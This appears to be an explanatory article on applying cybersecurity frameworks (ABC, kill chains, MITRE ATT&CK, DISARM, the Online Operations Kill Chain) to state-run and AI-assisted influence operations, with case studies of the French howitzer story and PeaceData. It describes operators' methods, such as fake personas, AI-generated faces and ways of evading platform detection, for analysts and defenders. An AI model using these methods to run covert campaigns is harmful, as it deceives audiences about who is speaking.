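# Using threat-intelligence frameworks to describe AI-enabled and state-run influence operations

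## What are influence operations, and why describe them with tools from cybersecurity?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do, usually while hiding who runs it or pays for it. Governments, political parties, companies and hired contractors run them, mostly through websites and social media accounts. The European Union's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), recorded 540 foreign incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 accounts and websites, and found AI tools in use in a quarter of the incidents. Investigators now tend to describe influence operations in terms from computer security, such as threat actors, tactics, techniques and kill chains. This practice took hold around 2019, and it suits some parts of the subject far better than others.

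### Four terms that overlap

Researchers have never settled on a shared vocabulary for influence operations. *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?* (Wanless and Pamment, 2019) noted the lack of a common terminology, and *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) still found little consensus. The widest definition, from *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023), covers any organised attempt to affect an audience toward a specific aim, including a polio vaccination drive or a fast-food billboard. Most investigators mean something narrower. For example, the definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers only deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions.

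Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a term from platform enforcement. Facebook used its policy of that name to find and remove influence operations, and *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reported takedowns of more than 50 networks in a year. Under its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, Meta applies the label to sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or look authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so a network can now qualify without any political purpose.

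The European Union prefers the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. EEAS (2021) proposed it to replace "disinformation", which the glossary of EEAS's *Report on FIMI Threats* (2023) limits to verifiably false or misleading information. FIMI is a pattern of behaviour that harms, or could harm, political processes. States, other groups or their proxies carry it out in a manipulative, intentional and coordinated way. The official wording also describes it as "mostly non-illegal", and EU DisinfoLab (2023), a research group, points out that this makes it hard to counter with existing law.

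State propaganda is persuasive material that a government makes, funds or directs. The government's role can be open, as when a state broadcaster uses its own name and logo, or hidden. For example, *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) lists the Baltnews sites as Kremlin-controlled outlets that looked independent.

An invented case shows where the four terms part company. The government of one country wants its neighbour to abandon a new container port.

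| What happens | Influence operation | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | FIMI | State propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government's television channel, under its own logo, broadcasts a series on ruined fishing grounds | In the widest sense only | No | Arguable | Yes |
| A contractor for the government runs forty accounts that pose as local fishermen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, hidden |
| The government secretly pays a real local columnist to attack the port | Yes | No, the columnist is genuine | Yes | Yes, hidden |
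| A rival port company inside the neighbouring country runs its own false fishermen | Yes | Yes | No, nobody foreign is involved | No |

The television series is the hardest row to classify. Before calling it FIMI, an analyst has to decide whether one-sided programming from an openly identified state channel is manipulative, and reasonable analysts will disagree about that.

### From judging content to describing behaviour

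Suppose every catch figure the forty fake fishermen quote is accurate. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, but readers would still be wrong about who is talking to them and how many people agree.

The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 relied on a similar gap. Its operators, very likely in Russia, promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration governance, was a genuine paper from the Migration Policy Institute, reposted under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The deception was in the byline, so checking the paper's claims would not have revealed it.

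Camille François, then at the network-analysis company Graphika, developed the standard framework for distinguishing the parts of an influence operation: actor, behaviour and content, or ABC. Manipulative actors knowingly run covert campaigns. Deceptive behaviour is the use of techniques, from automated accounts to paid commenters, that make a few people look like many. Harmful content is material that is objectionable in itself, such as promotion of a false cure. In 2019 François observed that public debate in the United States focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content. Governments' focus was understandable, because anyone can read a post but hardly anyone can see who controls the account. But legislators struggle to define harmful content, and human rights law protects much of the speech they would like to restrict.

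Evidence on each of the three also emerges at a different time. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts reported a toxic chemical release in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, and supported the story with videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. Investigators later established that the accounts were working together, and some years after that the platforms and the US government confirmed that the operator was the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg.

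Judging accounts by their behaviour appeals to platforms because they can act without deciding which political claims are true. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it had based the decision on "their behavior, not the content they posted". The content included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook did not need to rule on any of it. A ban on false identities applies to government and opposition alike, and Meta describes its rules as "agnostic of content or ideology".

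Describing campaigns by method also makes them easier to compare. Fake fishermen in one country and fake army veterans in another spread different messages but use the same method, which analysts can count across campaigns. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues took 81 campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, which other researchers had already tagged by technique, and sorted 80 of them into seven broad strategies. The most common strategy, putting a narrative into circulation by posting content, appeared in 97.5 percent of cases. Operators flooded the information space in 63.7 percent and tried to discredit or silence particular targets in 30 percent. Analysts learn very little from a category that includes nearly every campaign, so the value of the exercise depends on how narrowly the categories are defined.

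The neutrality is only partial. Somebody must still decide which behaviour is out of bounds, and EEAS named that decision in 2021 as a precondition for any response. The definitions also depend on intent. EEAS's current glossary defines tactics, techniques and procedures as patterns that threat actors use "with the intention to deceive", but server logs do not record intentions. Access to evidence is another problem. François described the gap between what platforms know about actors and behaviour and what everyone else knows as "immense". Although a reader can check a claim about fish stocks, few can check a claim that one office controls forty accounts.

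### Two models from computer security

Computer security already had well-developed ways to describe adversaries by what they do. One is the intrusion kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were dealing with persistent, well-funded intruders and adapted the idea from American military targeting doctrine, in which a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process.

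The kill chain has seven phases. Say a spy wants designs from an engineering firm. The spy searches conference programmes for the names of its engineers (reconnaissance), hides a remote-access program in a PDF (weaponization) and emails the file to one of them (delivery). Opening the file triggers a software flaw (exploitation), and the program installs itself on the machine (installation) and contacts a server the spy controls (command and control). The spy can copy the designs (actions on objectives) only after completing the first six phases.

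Each phase depends on the one before, so a defender can defeat an attempt by blocking any single phase. The larger benefit comes over time, because intruders have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, and defenders can detect them by what they reuse. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same intruder over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, while analysing it, discover a previously unknown flaw that the intruder meant to exploit. In March the intruder gets past the earlier defences with new packaging and a new delivery route, but the attempt fails because it relies on the same flaw. By June the defenders have protections at several phases.

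ATT&CK, a catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, describes intrusions in more detail than the kill chain does. MITRE began it in 2013 to document what intruders do on Windows networks, and compiles it mainly from public incident reports. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates the catalogue's three basic levels with the theft of credentials, such as passwords. A tactic is the intruder's goal, in this case to obtain credentials. A technique is how the intruder pursues that goal, such as by dumping the credentials that an operating system holds. A procedure is the specific way an intruder carried out the technique, such as using PowerShell, a scripting tool for Windows, to scrape credentials from the memory of a system process. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some of them.

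Strom, Applebaum and colleagues described the framework's design in *MITRE ATT&CK* partly to guide people building similar catalogues in other domains. Its levels fit the port campaign fairly well. Establishing accounts that locals will trust is a tactic, posing as fishermen is a technique, and the contractor's habit of taking every profile picture from the same harbour's tourist page is a procedure. MITRE uses "procedure" for a single recorded instance, whereas EEAS uses it for a combination of techniques across several tactics, possibly unique to one actor, which is closer to a signature.

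### The first transfers

In April 2019 the security technologist Bruce Schneier published a kill chain for propaganda in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*. He credits the idea to Anthony Soules, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, and draws most of the steps from Operation Infektion, the Soviet campaign of the 1980s that spread the rumour that the United States had created HIV. The eight steps are to find a society's divisions, plant distorted stories, mix in some truth, build audiences, conceal the source, cultivate people who will unwittingly amplify the stories, deny involvement, and aim for long-term impact. Schneier's revised version, in *8 Ways to Stay Ahead of Influence Operations*, makes building audiences the second step.

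The list is a sensible description of strategy but rather loose as a tool for investigators. "Play the long game", for example, is a disposition, so investigators cannot log it. The defence against the opening step is to mend the divisions, which Schneier concedes is "essentially an unfixable problem" and which no security team could take on.

Watts, a fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, stayed closer to what a platform's staff can observe. His chain begins with staging, the creation and upkeep of false personas. It then runs through reconnaissance, targeting, mimicry of how the audience talks, placement of content and amplification, and ends with mobilization, when real people start to act. Watts also noted that one skilled hacker can carry out a whole intrusion in sequence, whereas manipulators need scale and so work more like an assembly line. They either work under one roof,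 as at the Internet Research Agency, or hire separate firms for separate steps. He concluded that defenders facing a permanent centre most need to know who is responsible, while those facing a loose set of contractors do better to disrupt the methods.

The most thorough of the early versions is Bergh (2020), *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. It goes through the 2011 chain phase by phase, examining both the technology and what people do with it, an approach Bergh calls socio-technical. Reconnaissance is the search for divisive issues, weaponization is making content, and delivery is posting it. The later phases act on people's minds, so their terms have to be reinterpreted more heavily. Exploitation means winning attention. Installation means that posts become part of the "online information sediments", the layers of old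 material that later readers and ranking algorithms draw on. Command and control becomes "meaning making", the process by which readers fit a claim into their existing view of the world. The last phase is an action, or a failure to act, that would not otherwise have occurred. Bergh's chain is circular because people who share or answer a post produce new content.

Larger frameworks soon followed these sketches. One was DISARM, an open catalogue of techniques modelled on ATT&CK. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) set out another, the ten-phase Online Operations Kill Chain. Hutchins had also co-written the Lockheed Martin paper.

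### Where the analogy gives way

An intrusion succeeds when the intruder crosses a trusted boundary and establishes a presence on the other side. A technician can check whether this has happened, for example by looking for a spy's program running on an engineer's laptop.

Persuasion has no such mark. As Bergh puts it, an operator cannot issue commands that the targets "will automatically follow". Someone who reads the false fishermen's posts may ignore them, believe them and do nothing, or join a protest that she would have joined anyway. Even a very full record may not show whether a campaign made a difference. Yadav and colleagues examined the US government's campaign for the invasion of Iraq, in which President Bush and three senior officials made false claims about weapons of mass destruction or links to al-Qaeda on at least 532 occasions. By April 2003, 77 percent of Americans supported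 the invasion, but Yadav and colleagues conclude that it is "hard to say" whether the invasion would have happened without the campaign.

Security teams can rank software flaws with a standard severity score. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) notes that DISARM has no such score for influence incidents, because their effectiveness depends so much on context. Analysts often rate how far an incident spreads instead, for example on the six-category Breakout Scale, but this doesn't measure its effect.

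The rule that a defender needs to break only one link in the chain is also disputed. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) treats the kill chain as a list of places to intervene, without claiming that campaigns pass through ordered phases, but still holds that interrupting one stage is enough. Schneier disagrees because steps overlap, happen out of order and spread across many sites. Bergh goes further and judges a complete stop impossible because social media have no perimeter to defend. Much depends on timing. If a platform removes the forty accounts before they post, that part of the campaign is over. Once real fishermen have taken up the story, removing the accounts does not remove the story, and Schneier and Bergh have the stronger argument.

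Cyberattacks and influence operations also differ legally. Planting a remote-access program on a stranger's computer is a crime in most countries, whoever does it, but studying an audience, repeating a message, buying advertisements and courting well-known supporters are routine work for a campaign manager or a health ministry. Yadav and colleagues therefore judge an operation by the openness of its origins, the quality of its information and what it urges people to do, and they require it to pass on all three counts. An analyst cannot determine any of these from the name of a technique. "Posted content" could be a correct entry for both the false fishermen and the ministry promoting the port.

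## How does DISARM break an operation into tactics and techniques?

DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is a catalogue of techniques used in influence operations. An analyst who finds a network of renamed accounts or a doctored video looks up the matching entry and records its code. Colleagues elsewhere can then look for the same code in other cases. The EEAS chose DISARM for its first report on FIMI threats, and in 2023 the EU and the United States made it part of a common standard for sharing information about such threats.

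### From AMITT to DISARM

The catalogue began as an attempt to create a shared vocabulary for disinformation. In 2017 the media, the military and advertisers each had "a different set of words for disinformation components", according to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Disinformation TTP (Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) Framework* (2022). Sara-Jayne Terp, who had begun adapting information-security tools to disinformation, started working with Pablo Breuer, a US Navy veteran. In December 2018 they and a working group of the Credibility Coalition started a list of operators' techniques. The list became AMITT (2019), short for Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques. Its maintainers used AMITT in a volunteer response to Covid-19 disinformation and tested it with NATO and EU units.

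MITRE, which runs ATT&CK, built an extension of AMITT with Florida International University rather than taking over AMITT itself. *Structured Process for Information Campaign Evaluation (SP!CE)* (Venhaus, Fulk and colleagues, 2021) sets out the extension in full. SP!CE divides a campaign into planning influence, enabling it and engaging the audience. It also adds scores for how well a campaign is run and for its impact. Analysts rate impact under six headings, from "penetrate" to "motivate". AMITT was written for defenders, but one stated aim of SP!CE is to improve the design and execution of the United States' own influence campaigns.

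The teams behind AMITT and SP!CE merged the two into DISARM in 2022. The DISARM Foundation's *A brief history of DISARM* explains that MITRE kept SP!CE as a separate version with the scoring. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense still uses SP!CE.

The DISARM Foundation, a UK non-profit, maintains the merged catalogue. Anyone may copy and alter it, and a governance board is meant to decide which changes go into the master version, according to the foundation's *About us* page. Version 1.6 dates from November 2024. The current version, 1.6.1, has 16 tactics and 391 techniques, according to *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*, a guide by Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that investigates influence operations.

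### Phases, tactics and techniques

DISARM has four phases, which contain tactics, which in turn contain techniques. The phases matter least, since an analyst can code a case without them. DISARM's developers added them "so we could check we didn't miss anything".

| Phase | What the operator does | Tactics | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides on the outcome and the audience | Plan strategy; plan objectives; target audience analysis | Almost nothing, unless documents leak |
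| Prepare | Assembles people, accounts, channels and content | Develop narratives; develop content; establish assets; establish legitimacy; microtarget; select channels and affordances | The finished accounts, sites and posts, but seldom how anyone made them |
| Execute | Runs the action, from first exposure to wrap-up | Conduct pump priming; deliver content; maximise exposure; drive online harms; drive offline activity; persist in the information environment | A good deal, because the audience has to see it too |
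| Assess | Judges how well the action worked | Assess effectiveness | Almost nothing |

In DISARM, "affordances" are the features of a platform that an operator can exploit, such as its ranking algorithm or the kinds of content it allows. "Pump priming" is releasing material to a small audience before the general release, partly to refine the message.

Tactic codes begin with TA, and technique codes begin with T. A decimal point marks a sub-technique. For example, T0023 (Distort Facts) includes T0023.001 (Reframe Context) and T0023.002 (Edit Open-Source Content), which covers an operator who rewrites an online encyclopaedia entry. Of the 391 techniques, 103 are main entries like T0023 and 288 are sub-techniques. The numbers do not follow the order of an operation. Target audience analysis is TA13 although it belongs to the planning phase, and several of the higher-numbered tactics correspond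 to steps in SP!CE.

The DISARM repository also lists tasks, incidents and other kinds of entry, but it has no counterpart to ATT&CK's procedures. The analyst would therefore have to use their own notes to record the port contractor's habit of taking every profile picture from one tourist page, even though this detail is the most likely to connect the forty accounts with the contractor's next job.

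All of these entries belong to the Red framework, which catalogues what operators do. DISARM also has a Blue framework, a list of 140 countermeasures that began at a workshop in November 2019. Each countermeasure is listed under the earliest tactic at which a defender could use it, and the repository links it to the techniques it is meant to counter. The Blue framework is less mature than the Red, and DISARM's maintainers advise "caution to anyone using" it. It includes measures, such as censorship, that they associate with authoritarian governments. When investigators write that they coded a case with DISARM, they almost always mean the Red framework.

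### Coding the story of the resold howitzers

In 2022 France supplied Ukraine with CAESAR howitzers, large guns mounted on trucks. On June 20 a French lawyer, Régis de Castelnau, tweeted that Russia had captured two of them and that engineers at Uralvagonzavod, a Russian arms manufacturer, were studying them. When other users asked for a source, he named the FSB, Russia's security service. Uralvagonzavod replied on its Telegram channel, sarcastically asking him to thank President Macron. Russian media then reported the capture as news, and some outlets added, without evidence, that France had confirmed it.

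France's General Staff called the story "completely implausible". Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, then claimed instead that Russia had destroyed four of the guns and that two more had reached Uralvagonzavod through the black market for $120,000. The blog BulgarianMilitary.com combined the lawyer's tweet with an article from a pro-Kremlin site, and Telegram channels cited the blog as independent confirmation. Detector Media's *The Ukrainian military sold French self-propelled guns to the Russians* records the claim that spread from there, that Ukrainian soldiers had sold two guns through an intermediary for $120,000 each. In July the *Financial Times* reported that European governments feared weapons smuggling from Ukraine, and Russian channels celebrated the headline as proof.

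The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reconstructed this sequence in eight steps. Its *How Russia promoted the claim that Ukraine re-sold French howitzers for profit* (2022) gives enough detail to test DISARM's labels against evidence. The best-supported labels come first.

| Evidence | Candidate technique | What the analyst has to infer |
|---|---|---|
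| The state news agency RIA quoted the General Staff calling the capture "improbable, even implausible", then wrote that it had implicitly admitted the possibility | Reframe Context | Very little; the quotation and the gloss are both public |
| BulgarianMilitary.com and several channels revived older claims that Ukraine sold Western arms on the dark web | Leverage Existing Narratives | Very little; the older claims are on record |
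| A commentator whom the blog cited mixed debunked claims with a genuine remark by Interpol's chief about weapons after wars | Seed Kernel of Truth | That the true remark was there to make the false claims credible |
| RIA complained that the French military had offered nothing to refute the capture | Demand Insurmountable Proof | That no answer would have satisfied RIA |
| The blog quoted a professor of climate change policy on artillery | Use Fake Experts | That the blog meant to mislead and was not just careless |
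| A French lawyer published the claim first and named the FSB as his source | Cultivate Ignorant Agents | That somebody cultivated him, and that he did not realise it |
| State outlets and pro-Kremlin channels repeated one another | Facilitate State Propaganda | That somebody organised groups of people to do it |
| The *Financial Times* wrote about weapons smuggling | Attract Traditional Media | That the howitzer story prompted the article |

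The last two labels fit less well than they first appear to. The official definition of "Facilitate State Propaganda" is narrower than its title. The version 1.6 entry, which the threat-intelligence company dogesec has reproduced, covers organising citizens around the state's message and coordinating "paid or volunteer groups" to push it. DFRLab describes news agencies, a blog and a string of Telegram channels, but no organised body of volunteers. An analyst who applies the label has either assumed there was one or chosen the technique by its title.

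The newspaper label is wrong. The *Financial Times* article never mentioned the howitzers, and the newspaper already had reason to cover the subject because the EU had opened a support hub to track possible smuggling. Russian channels presented a real headline about a general risk as confirmation of a specific sale, which is another case of Reframe Context. Anyone who relied on the label when counting cases would wrongly record that the story had reached a major Western newspaper, when it had stayed inside pro-Kremlin media.

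The lawyer is harder to classify. He may have worked knowingly with Russian officials, they may have used him without his understanding it, or he may have repeated something he had read and exaggerated where it came from. An analyst who applies "Cultivate Ignorant Agents" is choosing the second explanation. More recent entries let analysts avoid that choice by recording the role a person presents separately from whether the role is genuine. For instance, the entry on activists in the DISARM Foundation's repository pairs the code for an activist persona with a second code for "authentic" or "fabricated". De Castelnau is a real lawyer, so an analyst can safely label him "authentic". But the activist entry gives the same code to a genuine activist who takes money to spread a false story and one who has been tricked into it, so the label doesn't show whether he took part knowingly, which is what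 an investigator would most like to know.

The story returned in April 2024, when social media users again claimed that Ukraine had sold two of the guns. France 24's *Debunking false rumours that Ukraine sold Russia its French-made artillery* (2024) traced the claim to the posts from two years earlier. An analyst could reasonably record Leverage Existing Narratives again, but that would not show whether the same people revived the story or whether anyone planned the revival.

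### What outsiders fill in

Every label that held up in the howitzer case describes something that people published, and none required knowledge of a plan. AMITT's Disinformation Pyramid diagram already illustrated this problem. It has campaigns at the top, followed by incidents, narratives and, at the bottom, "artifacts", meaning individual messages, images and accounts. An operator sees the pyramid from the top, while a defender usually starts with the artifacts and works upwards.

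Analysts therefore rely mostly on assumption when they describe the planning phase. DISARM has an entry for operations that seek geopolitical advantage, and an analyst could plausibly apply it to the howitzer story because doubts about Ukraine's honesty would help Russia, but that would only be inferring the objective from who benefits. Nobody outside has seen an objective, a budget or an audience study, and some of the people who spread the story may only have wanted to attract readers. The assessment phase is equally hidden from outsiders, though operators may track shares and comments closely.

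Preparation is only partly visible to investigators. An investigator can examine a finished website and sometimes learn when its owner registered it, but has to guess how many people wrote the articles and whether they tested them on a small group first. Hacked files, court documents and a platform's internal records can fill some of these gaps, but few analysts have them.

Assumptions of this kind distort totals across cases. If analysts routinely enter a planning technique because every operation must have had a plan, a count of planning techniques across a hundred cases measures the analysts' habits. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues avoided this problem when they derived their seven strategies from DISARM. They built the strategies from preparation and execution techniques and left out planning and assessment, reasoning that these apply to every campaign.

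Leaving a cell empty is more honest, but an empty cell can mean either that the operators did not use the technique or that nobody was in a position to see it. Both look the same in the matrix, so an analyst who knows which is true should note it.

### The Hybrid CoE test

The most detailed published evaluation of DISARM, *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards* (Newman, 2022), is favourable. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), a research and training body in Helsinki, published it in November 2022 in collaboration with NATO's strategic communications centre. Newman asked whether communications professionals new to DISARM could adopt it quickly, and whether specialist threat analysts could regard it as credible.

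Newman judged the framework from the points of view of two invented "user capability personas", a communications practitioner and a threat analyst. No real professional of either kind took part, and Newman interviewed only DISARM's co-creators. The test case was Operation Ghostwriter, a campaign that combined hacking with false stories critical of NATO. Newman listed 15 incidents aimed at Poland between February 2020 and March 2021, drawing mainly on reports by the security company Mandiant. Newman then matched techniques to DISARM's codes, looked up countermeasures and converted one incident into STIX, the format for exchanging threat data.

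Newman then scored the experience of using DISARM against two checklists. The first was the ten rules for usable software that Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich devised in 1990, and DISARM satisfied all nine that Newman considered applicable. It also satisfied all ten principles on the second, a list of credibility principles from the field of sustainability standards. Newman concluded that a practitioner with basic skills would find the framework "intuitive to learn and easy to use", and recommended it to governments, platforms, companies and civil society.

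Having an expert review a tool against a checklist is a normal way to find design faults and is much cheaper than recruiting users, but it cannot show how quickly users learn the tool or how often they make mistakes. The scoring was also generous. Newman noted that the web tool for building DISARM matrices had no undo button, but still marked it as meeting the software rule that requires an easy way to back out of an error. Newman also passed DISARM on reliability because its guides and categories were clearly defined, though nobody had checked whether two analysts using them would choose the same codes.

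Newman cautioned that the exercise was retrospective and used a well-documented campaign, so it did not show how DISARM performs during an incident. It was also only in English, though Newman expected other languages to make no difference. Newman added that DISARM cannot store or display data by itself, and that real-time work would need purpose-built software. The test shows that one careful person could code a known case and export the result, but the conclusion about novices is a prediction.

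Newman's worked example is a tweet posted on January 12, 2021, by someone who had taken over the account of Iwona Michałek, a Polish deputy minister. The tweet called the governing party one of "murderers, thieves, and executioners" and said Michałek wanted nothing more to do with it. Newman recorded three techniques: Hijack Legitimate Account, Memes, and Twitter. The false story itself went into a free-text description. The entry lists Michałek, the victim, under the question about what kinds of actors were involved.

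### What the matrix keeps and what it loses

DISARM works best on behaviour that is visible, specific and likely to recur. Debunk.org investigated a group of pro-Kremlin accounts on X with names such as @SprinterFamily and @SprinterIII. Several seemed to have been suspended, but the operators had renamed their accounts and carried on. X gives every account a number that stays the same when its name changes, and the investigators found only two numbers behind all the names. DISARM has a code for renaming accounts in this way, so an analyst in another country who sees the same trick can search for the code and find the Sprinter case.

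Broader codes are less useful for comparison. Debunk.org also studied an operation before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election in which someone posing as a journalist from the news outlet Meduza lured candidates into interviews. A Belarusian state channel later posted the interviews on YouTube, dubbed into Lithuanian. This case shares two codes with the Sprinter network, Distort Facts and Geographic Segmentation. Debunk.org presents the overlap as an example of what shared codes make possible, and it works as a demonstration of the method. But most foreign campaigns distort facts and target a particular country, so the match is weak evidence that the two operations are connected.

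Both reports also list T0090, a code for creating inauthentic accounts, but version 1.6.1 does not include it. A list of codes is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

The matrix also helps investigators notice behaviours they might otherwise miss. The DISARM Foundation's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes it as a checklist of harmful behaviours that are common in influence operations. For example, an investigator focused on a network's posts may not think to check whether it was also raising money, as the Sprinter accounts were. With DISARM's fundraising entry in front of them, they are more likely to check.

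The techniques under DISARM's Develop Narratives tactic describe ways of building a narrative, such as attaching it to an existing conspiracy theory, but not what the narrative claims. The howitzer story's claims changed within weeks. The story first claimed that Russian troops had captured the guns, which made the French look foolish and the Russians strong. It later claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had sold them, which made Ukraine look corrupt and gave Western voters a reason to stop sending weapons. A list of techniques could stay the same through that change, even though a government deciding how to reply would need to know about it first.

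The story also had a different message for each audience. In DFRLab's reading, Western audiences were meant to conclude that Ukraine could not be trusted, Russians that their army was beating a powerless West, and Ukrainians that their supply of weapons might end. Geographic Segmentation would record that the audiences were separate, but not these intended conclusions. The coding would also lose the tone. Uralvagonzavod considered its own guns superior and was joking at France's expense when it asked the lawyer to thank Macron, but a request coded as a reply to a post would look the same whether it was a joke or sincere.

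A filled cell also doesn't show how much a technique mattered. Newman counted compromised social media accounts in 10 of the 15 Ghostwriter incidents and a fabricated press release in one, but on a matrix of the whole campaign each technique would fill one cell. Analysts can add scores, colours and comments in the web tool to mark which techniques mattered most. But DISARM has no common scale for these scores, so one team's "3" may not mean the same as another's. SP!CE was an attempt to supply a common scale, but the scoring stayed with MITRE when the two catalogues merged.

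Intent causes the most trouble because many DISARM labels imply it, but the framework has no separate field for it. "Seeding" a kernel of truth and "cultivating" an ignorant agent are both deliberate acts, so an analyst who picks either label is making a finding about someone's state of mind. The exported list presents that finding the same way as the finding that an account changed its name. Debunk.org advises analysts to describe what they saw in plain words before choosing any code, and to keep the evidence beside each code. In the howitzer example, an analyst would first write "a blog quoted a climate professor about artillery" and then decide whether the professor was a fake expert or a real expert quoted outside their field.

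## What do the Online Operations Kill Chain and the Diamond Model show that a list of techniques does not?

A list of techniques records what an operator did, but not the order of events or the links between pieces of evidence, such as an email address that two fake accounts share. The Online Operations Kill Chain arranges an operator's behaviour by stage, so investigators can see how early they might have caught the operation. The Diamond Model connects the evidence, so investigators can use what they know about an operation to look for what they don't.

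### Ten phases

Nimmo and Hutchins worked at Meta when they published the kill chain in March 2023, and they based it on the kinds of abuse that Meta's investigators regularly handle. Each of its ten phases is a tactic, which analysts break down into techniques and then procedures. DISARM has no place to record the port contractor's habit of using one tourist page for profile pictures, but in the kill chain it would be a procedure for disguising assets.

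| Phase | What an investigator looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Accounts, email and IP addresses, web domains, companies, offices | The Internet Research Agency rented offices in Saint Petersburg in 2013 |
| 2. Disguising assets | Invented people and news brands, stolen or generated profile pictures | Iranian spies posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor |
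| 3. Gathering information | Searches for targets, bulk copying of public data | The Internet Research Agency tracked the size and activity of American social media groups |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Shared spreadsheets, private channels, training material | An anti-vaccine network in France and Italy trained members on Telegram |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Trial messages, or variants of one post that break a rule to different degrees | Russian military intelligence sent test emails before its 2016 attack on Hillary Clinton's campaign |
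| 6. Evading detection | Repeated efforts to get past filters or avoid notice | Doppelganger, a Russian operation that cloned European news sites, hid the clones from readers outside the target country |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posts with no visible attempt to reach anyone in particular | Secondary Infektion, another Russian operation, posted about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service |
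| 8. Targeted engagement | Advertisements, hashtags, replies or emails aimed at a chosen audience | An Iranian operation used pro-independence hashtags to reach Scots in 2021 |
| 9. Compromising assets | Phishing, malware, takeovers of other people's accounts | Ghostwriter used hijacked email accounts to enter social media accounts |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Replacement accounts, new domains, deleted records, denials | Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, revived a banned persona with the words "This is my new account" |

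Some neighbouring phases are easy to confuse. Disguise is fairly static, since an operator picks a persona and maintains it, whereas evasion takes continual effort. Engagement means only that the operator tried to interact with outsiders, so a hashtag aimed at Scottish voters counts as targeted engagement even if none of them saw it.

Most kill chains begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins put two phases before it, because an operator who wants to study people on social media will probably need to get an account and make it look plausible first.

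The Online Operations Kill Chain covers only behaviour that investigators can observe or demonstrate with high confidence, which excludes an operation's strategic goal. An analyst should therefore fill in "coordinating and planning" only when there is evidence, such as a spreadsheet that somebody found, and not on the assumption that every operation has a plan. This avoids much of the guesswork in DISARM's planning phase, but some inference remains. For example, an analyst who records five versions of a post as a test of the platform's defences is still making a claim about why the operator wrote them.

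### PeaceData, phase by phase

PeaceData was a website that posed as an independent left-wing news outlet. The Internet Research Agency ran it in 2020, and Facebook and Twitter exposed it that September. Nimmo and Hutchins reconstructed the operation from the platforms' announcements, a Graphika report and accounts some of its unwitting writers gave the press.

The operators acquired two web domains, email addresses, a PayPal account and profiles on Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and sites for freelance work. They disguised these assets with invented staff, who had AI-generated faces and job titles such as editor or deputy editor. The same invented staff appeared on several platforms, so a suspicious reader who looked one of them up would find matching profiles. The operators gathered information by copying articles from real news sites and looking for freelance writers and the job boards those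 writers used. They coordinated over encrypted email and WhatsApp, and created a fake publishing partnership with other websites.

Their main way of evading detection was to hire real people. They recruited native-speaking writers and a professional translator, and had an unwitting American run political advertisements on Facebook. They also moved conversations with recruits from social media to email.

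Engagement was mostly targeted. The operators advertised for writers, messaged candidates on LinkedIn and paid contributors through PayPal. They gave some articles a political slant, posted links in politically sympathetic Facebook groups and asked the writers to share their work with their own followers. To keep the operation going, they gave unwitting people administrative rights over its social media assets. After the exposure, they denied everything, in public and in private messages to contributors.

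Nimmo and Hutchins entered "no evidence" for indiscriminate engagement and compromised assets. This is better than an empty cell in a DISARM matrix, because a reader can tell that somebody considered the question. But their case study has no entry for testing defences, so a reader can't tell whether they considered it.

A DISARM coding would list the generated faces and the hired writers side by side. Putting the phases in order shows an investigator that the fake editors probably existed before the site had published anything by the freelancers they recruited. LinkedIn had a chance to notice a newsroom of people with generated faces, and every stranger who received a recruiting message had a chance to become suspicious. But the evidence was scattered. PayPal could see the payments, the job boards the advertisements, and the writers the emails. Nimmo and Hutchins want investigators to share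 a framework largely because a detail that looks trivial to one team may be what another needs.

The case also shows that counting entries can overstate the number of activities. Recruiting freelancers appears under gathering information, evading detection and targeted engagement, so it would be counted three times.

### Catching the next operation earlier

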